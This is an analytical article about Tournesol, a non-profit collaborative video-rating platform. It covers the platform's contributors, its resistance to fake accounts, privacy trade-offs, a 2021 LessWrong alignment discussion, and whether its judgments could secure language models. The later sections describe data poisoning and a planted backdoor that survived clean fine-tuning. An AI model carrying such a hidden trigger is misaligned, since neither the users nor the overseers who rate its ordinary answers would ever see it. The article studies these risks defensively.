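In the 2023 paper, Hoang and colleagues reported that over 7,000 people received the recommendations, on the website or through a browser extension that displays them on YouTube. They also reported over 2,000 new comparisons a week. At that pace, the total would have reached 190,000 within about six months, so either contributors slowed down or the 2024 paper used an old count. The average user had made about 19 comparisons.

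More recent figures cover only the extension. Tournesol's page for the Firefox version lists 1,968 users, and Chromeboard's *Tournesol Extension*, a page that tracks Chrome software, listed more than 4,000 in February 2026. The total is about 6,000 people, not counting those who use only the website, so the audience has probably not grown much since 2023. Tournesol is still active, however, and released a new Firefox version in May 2026.

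Tournesol began as a spare-time project. Hoang told VentureBeat in 2022 that he and a few friends had spent a year building the platform before they founded the non-profit association in April 2021. EPFL contributed to the code, as did two technology companies, PolyConseil and Kleis, through their "Tech for Good" programme. The program that calculates the scores takes 40 minutes on a modest four-core server, so contributors can't immediately see the effect of a comparison.

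Tournesol is still linked to EPFL through research. *The Benefits of Diversity*, from February 2026, has five authors, two of whom gave EPFL as an affiliation. One of the two, Oscar Villemaud, also belonged to the association. Peva Blanchard, who helped invent Krum in 2017, has worked on Tournesol's scoring methods while at Kleis.

### Who contributes

In 2022, Hoang called the lack of data Tournesol's main limitation "by far". Contributors choose which videos to compare, so they spread their comparisons thinly across many videos. On the forum *Tournesol (English)*, an active user reported making about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos, about half of which nobody else had compared. The same user posted a popular video that 47 people had compared 136 times.

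Tournesol offered recommendations in English, French and German in 2022. It is unclear how many contributors use each language, but written reviews on Mozilla's *Recensions par Tournesol Extension* are in French. Hoang makes science videos on YouTube, and his viewers may be more likely than others to join.

Hoang and colleagues "suspect large biases" among contributors. One possible remedy is to predict how people who don't take part would vote, which would give more weight to contributors from under-represented groups. But attackers could then claim to belong to those groups. Suppose 90 contributors come from one half of the population and 10 from the other, and five attackers join the smaller group. The attackers have 4.8% of the votes if everyone counts equally, but 16.7% if each half of the population receives half the voting rights.

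Contributors can also influence one another. VentureBeat mentions research on Reddit showing that a single extra vote for a comment can lead other people to vote for it. Tournesol reduces this risk by hiding other people's votes while a contributor compares two videos. But the extension recommends videos that already have high scores, which may bring them more viewers and ratings.

### Effects on viewers, and a comparison with Community Notes

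Tournesol aims to change which information people see, but its developers had not measured whether it does by September 2024, when Hoang and colleagues listed experiments on people's viewing habits as future work. They had not surveyed users about the new scoring program either, although several active users told them it interpreted their comparisons much better. Tournesol's Firefox extension has an average rating of 4.9 out of 5, but only 45 people have rated it, and people who dislike such a tool are unlikely to install it.

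There is better evidence about Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) introduced in 2021. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users' ratings determine which notes everyone sees. Like Tournesol, it favours broad agreement over strong support from one side.

Hoang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yuwei Chuai and co-authors, which found that introducing Community Notes did not reduce engagement with misinformation on Twitter because the approval process was too slow. They also cite a Wired report that disinformation groups had infiltrated the system and were coordinating their votes. This evidence comes from the system's early years, and none of it predates 2023.

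Speed matters less for Tournesol than for Community Notes, because a good explanation of climate change is still worth recommending months later, while a false post may do most of its harm within hours. This doesn't show that Tournesol works better, since Community Notes had a disappointing result in a test of its effect on the public and Tournesol had not been tested this way. Tournesol also reaches people who chose to install it, while X can show a note to everyone who sees the post. Hoang expected that persuading large companies to use Tournesol's scores would be "a huge challenge".

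### The 2021 discussion on LessWrong

*Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses whether Tournesol could help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. According to the post, Hoang thought that YouTube's recommendation algorithm had a high probability of becoming an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad human-level abilities, within about ten years. If so, Tournesol would be a direct attempt to align it.

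The post described this as less likely but worth discussing. YouTube's algorithm is designed to maximize viewing time, and it might learn to make people more predictable. For example, it could recommend polarizing political videos, which would lead viewers to look for more of them. People watched a billion hours of YouTube a day, and 70% of that came from recommendations, according to the company.

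Readers raised several doubts:

- **Cost.** One reader estimated that an algorithm 100 times larger would have to bring in about 30 times as much revenue to pay for itself. The writer replied that better recommendations might also make people watch more advertisements. The reader had meanwhile become less sure of the argument.
- **Competition.** The same reader pointed out that YouTube was not trying to build a general intelligence, so a company that was trying would probably succeed first. The writer agreed.
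- **Incentives.** Another reader argued that a model trained to predict past data gains nothing by influencing the future. The writer agreed, but expected the problem to arise with reinforcement learning, and mentioned a paper on a recommendation method that researchers had tried on YouTube.
- **Fake ratings.** A reader worried that a few trolls with bots could take over the scores, and suggested a button for disputing a rating. A member of the project replied that the algorithms were "by no means a final solution" and suggested asking for a written comment from anyone who claimed to be very confident.

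The doubt about competition has held up best, since the most general AI systems of 2026 are language models and not recommendation algorithms.

The writer also argued that a large collection of human judgments, including real errors and attacks, would be useful even without YouTube because researchers could test alignment methods on it under realistic conditions. There is little sign of this so far. In 2024, Hoang and colleagues still described training language models on Tournesol's data as a future possibility. Even *The Benefits of Diversity* and the 2025 paper by Fageot and colleagues, both from Tournesol's own researchers, tested new scoring methods on artificial data.

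### How far the theorems still apply

The poisoning theorem is no longer alarming when applied to a single score. If scores range from −100 to 100 and one of a video's 1,000 raters is a poisoner, the minimum error in estimating the honest raters' average is 100/999, or about 0.1 points. With one poisoner among 11 raters, the minimum error is 10 points. The number of raters matters much more here than the number of videos.

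Attackers can also concentrate on one video, where a small share of all accounts can be a majority of the raters. If ten of 10,000 accounts (0.1%) are fake and all ten rate a video that five honest people have rated, they make up two-thirds of its raters. No method that treats all accounts equally can protect that video, so Tournesol needs its trust scores.

Disagreement among honest people makes Tournesol easier to attack, as it does with large models. Suppose 100 honest people have equal votes and their personal scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Ignoring the rule that pulls scores towards zero, Tournesol's combined score is the value with 20% of the votes below it, which is −0.6. Ten attackers who give the lowest possible score move it to −0.76. If the honest people all agreed, the ten attackers could not move it.

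Tournesol's trust scores ultimately depend on a few people. In 2023, its managers manually chose which email domains to trust, although they published the list and suggested that contributors should eventually govern it together. People with addresses at universities and international organizations are unlikely to represent the public, so using email domains to guard against fake accounts may add to the bias among contributors.

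Outsiders cannot fully check the results either. The code is open and anyone can download the public comparisons, but the scores also depend on private ones, so contributors have to trust the association's server. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want many parties to be able to verify the training of large models, and Tournesol does not yet meet that standard.

### Privacy with few raters

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 version of Tournesol offers differential privacy. A contributor can keep a rating private, for instance to avoid retaliation from an employer, but the rating still affects the public score. Suppose an employee privately rates a video that criticizes their company, and nobody else has rated it. Under the 2024 rules, a very favourable rating gives the video a score of about 1, and a very unfavourable one gives it −5. A manager who sees the score and knows that the employee rated the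 video can tell whether the rating was favourable.

Adding random noise, the standard remedy, would ruin the scores. Before conversion to the displayed scale, one person with a full vote can change a score by up to 0.1. The formula used earlier for private averages requires noise about 7.3 times as large, or 0.73, for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A video needs only about 0.20 on this scale for Tournesol to recommend it, so noise alone would push about 39% of unrated videos over the threshold. Giving the same protection to someone who rated 20 videos would require even more noise.

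A more refined method could add less noise to videos with many raters. But most of Tournesol's videos have so few raters that privacy and accuracy conflict, just as they do in a large model because of its many parameters.

### The price of security in accuracy

Tournesol also loses accuracy by limiting the influence of untrusted users. Suppose a thousand honest newcomers, none with a trusted address or a vouch, all love an excellent video. Together they receive voting rights of 2, which under the 2024 rule can raise the video's displayed score only to 5. A thousand fake accounts could do the same for a bad video. The program can't tell the two groups' votes apart, so the limit that protects against fake accounts also discards most of the information in the honest newcomers' votes.

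Unless contributors vouch for one another, at least eight people with trusted addresses must support a video before newcomers can raise its score to the threshold of 20. A video with a single rater can reach at most 2.5, so the hundred or so videos that only the forum user had compared could not be recommended. Tournesol therefore misses many good videos so that it recommends few bad ones. This is reasonable for a recommendation service because viewers need only a few good videos a day, but it makes the data less useful to anyone who wants scores for all videos.

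The researchers are looking for ways to learn more from the same amount of effort by contributors. *The Benefits of Diversity* describes simple ratings as quick to give but poor at distinguishing between the best videos, and comparisons as better at this but requiring more thought. For the same total effort, combining the two gave better results than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the program chose which of those items to compare. The method limits the effect of each rating or comparison, but a stricter limit makes the scores fit the data less well.

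Another option is to estimate the scores of unrated videos automatically. Fageot and colleagues propose giving each YouTube channel a score and each video a smaller correction, so that one comparison also provides information about other videos on the same channels. They prove that, under this method, preferring a video in a comparison never lowers its score. But attackers could influence the scores of videos they had never compared, which Tournesol's current rules prevent.

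### Whether secure judgments could secure a language model

Even if Tournesol's judgments were perfect, the videos it covers could not replace the web as training data. If the average video lasts 15 minutes, at 150 words a minute, the transcripts of all 35,000 contain about 79 million words. That is 2% of the English Wikipedia, and less than a hundred-thousandth of the text that Apertus learned from. Developers would still have to train the model on unchecked text first and use the judgments afterwards.

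They could use the judgments for fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer. But this training can have the opposite effect from the one a contributor intended. Fageot and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Suppose it scores videos only by length, giving 0.5 points for every ten minutes, so a ten-minute video scores 0.5 and a twenty-minute video scores 1. If a contributor says that the shorter one is better, training might reverse the order by changing the points for every ten minutes from 0.5 to −0.5. The shorter video now ranks higher, but its own score has fallen from 0.5 to −0.5.

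Researchers have observed the same problem in language models, where training can make a preferred answer less likely. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) identifies a weaker property that many models have. Roughly, a small change in favour of one answer raises that answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if both probabilities fall. This helps explain why such training usually works, but it does not limit what a dishonest contributor can do to the model's other answers.

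Tournesol's guarantees do not extend to language models trained on its scores either. They limit how far one person can move a video's score, but nobody has shown how a small change in some scores would affect such a model. A separate method, *Tuning without Peeking*, does limit the influence of poisoned preferences on fine-tuning, but it does not address flaws in the original model.

Whether good judgments can repair that model depends on the kind of poisoning. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, clean fine-tuning removed most of a model's bias towards one company, so secure judgments might also reduce propaganda. But the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted worked more often after clean training. A contributor who rates ordinary answers would never see the trigger, so they would have no reason to mark anything down. Preference judgments also don't erase private text that a model has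 memorized, although they may make the model less likely to repeat it.

A secure database is more promising for systems that don't need a language model's general knowledge. A service that ranks existing videos can use the judgments directly, without any uncontrolled training data, which is how Tournesol already works. A company could also use the scores to decide which sources its chatbot may cite when it searches the web. This would keep sites like those in the Pravda network out of the search results even if the chatbot had been trained on their articles, but contributors would have to rate far more than 35,000 videos for the scores to cover most questions.
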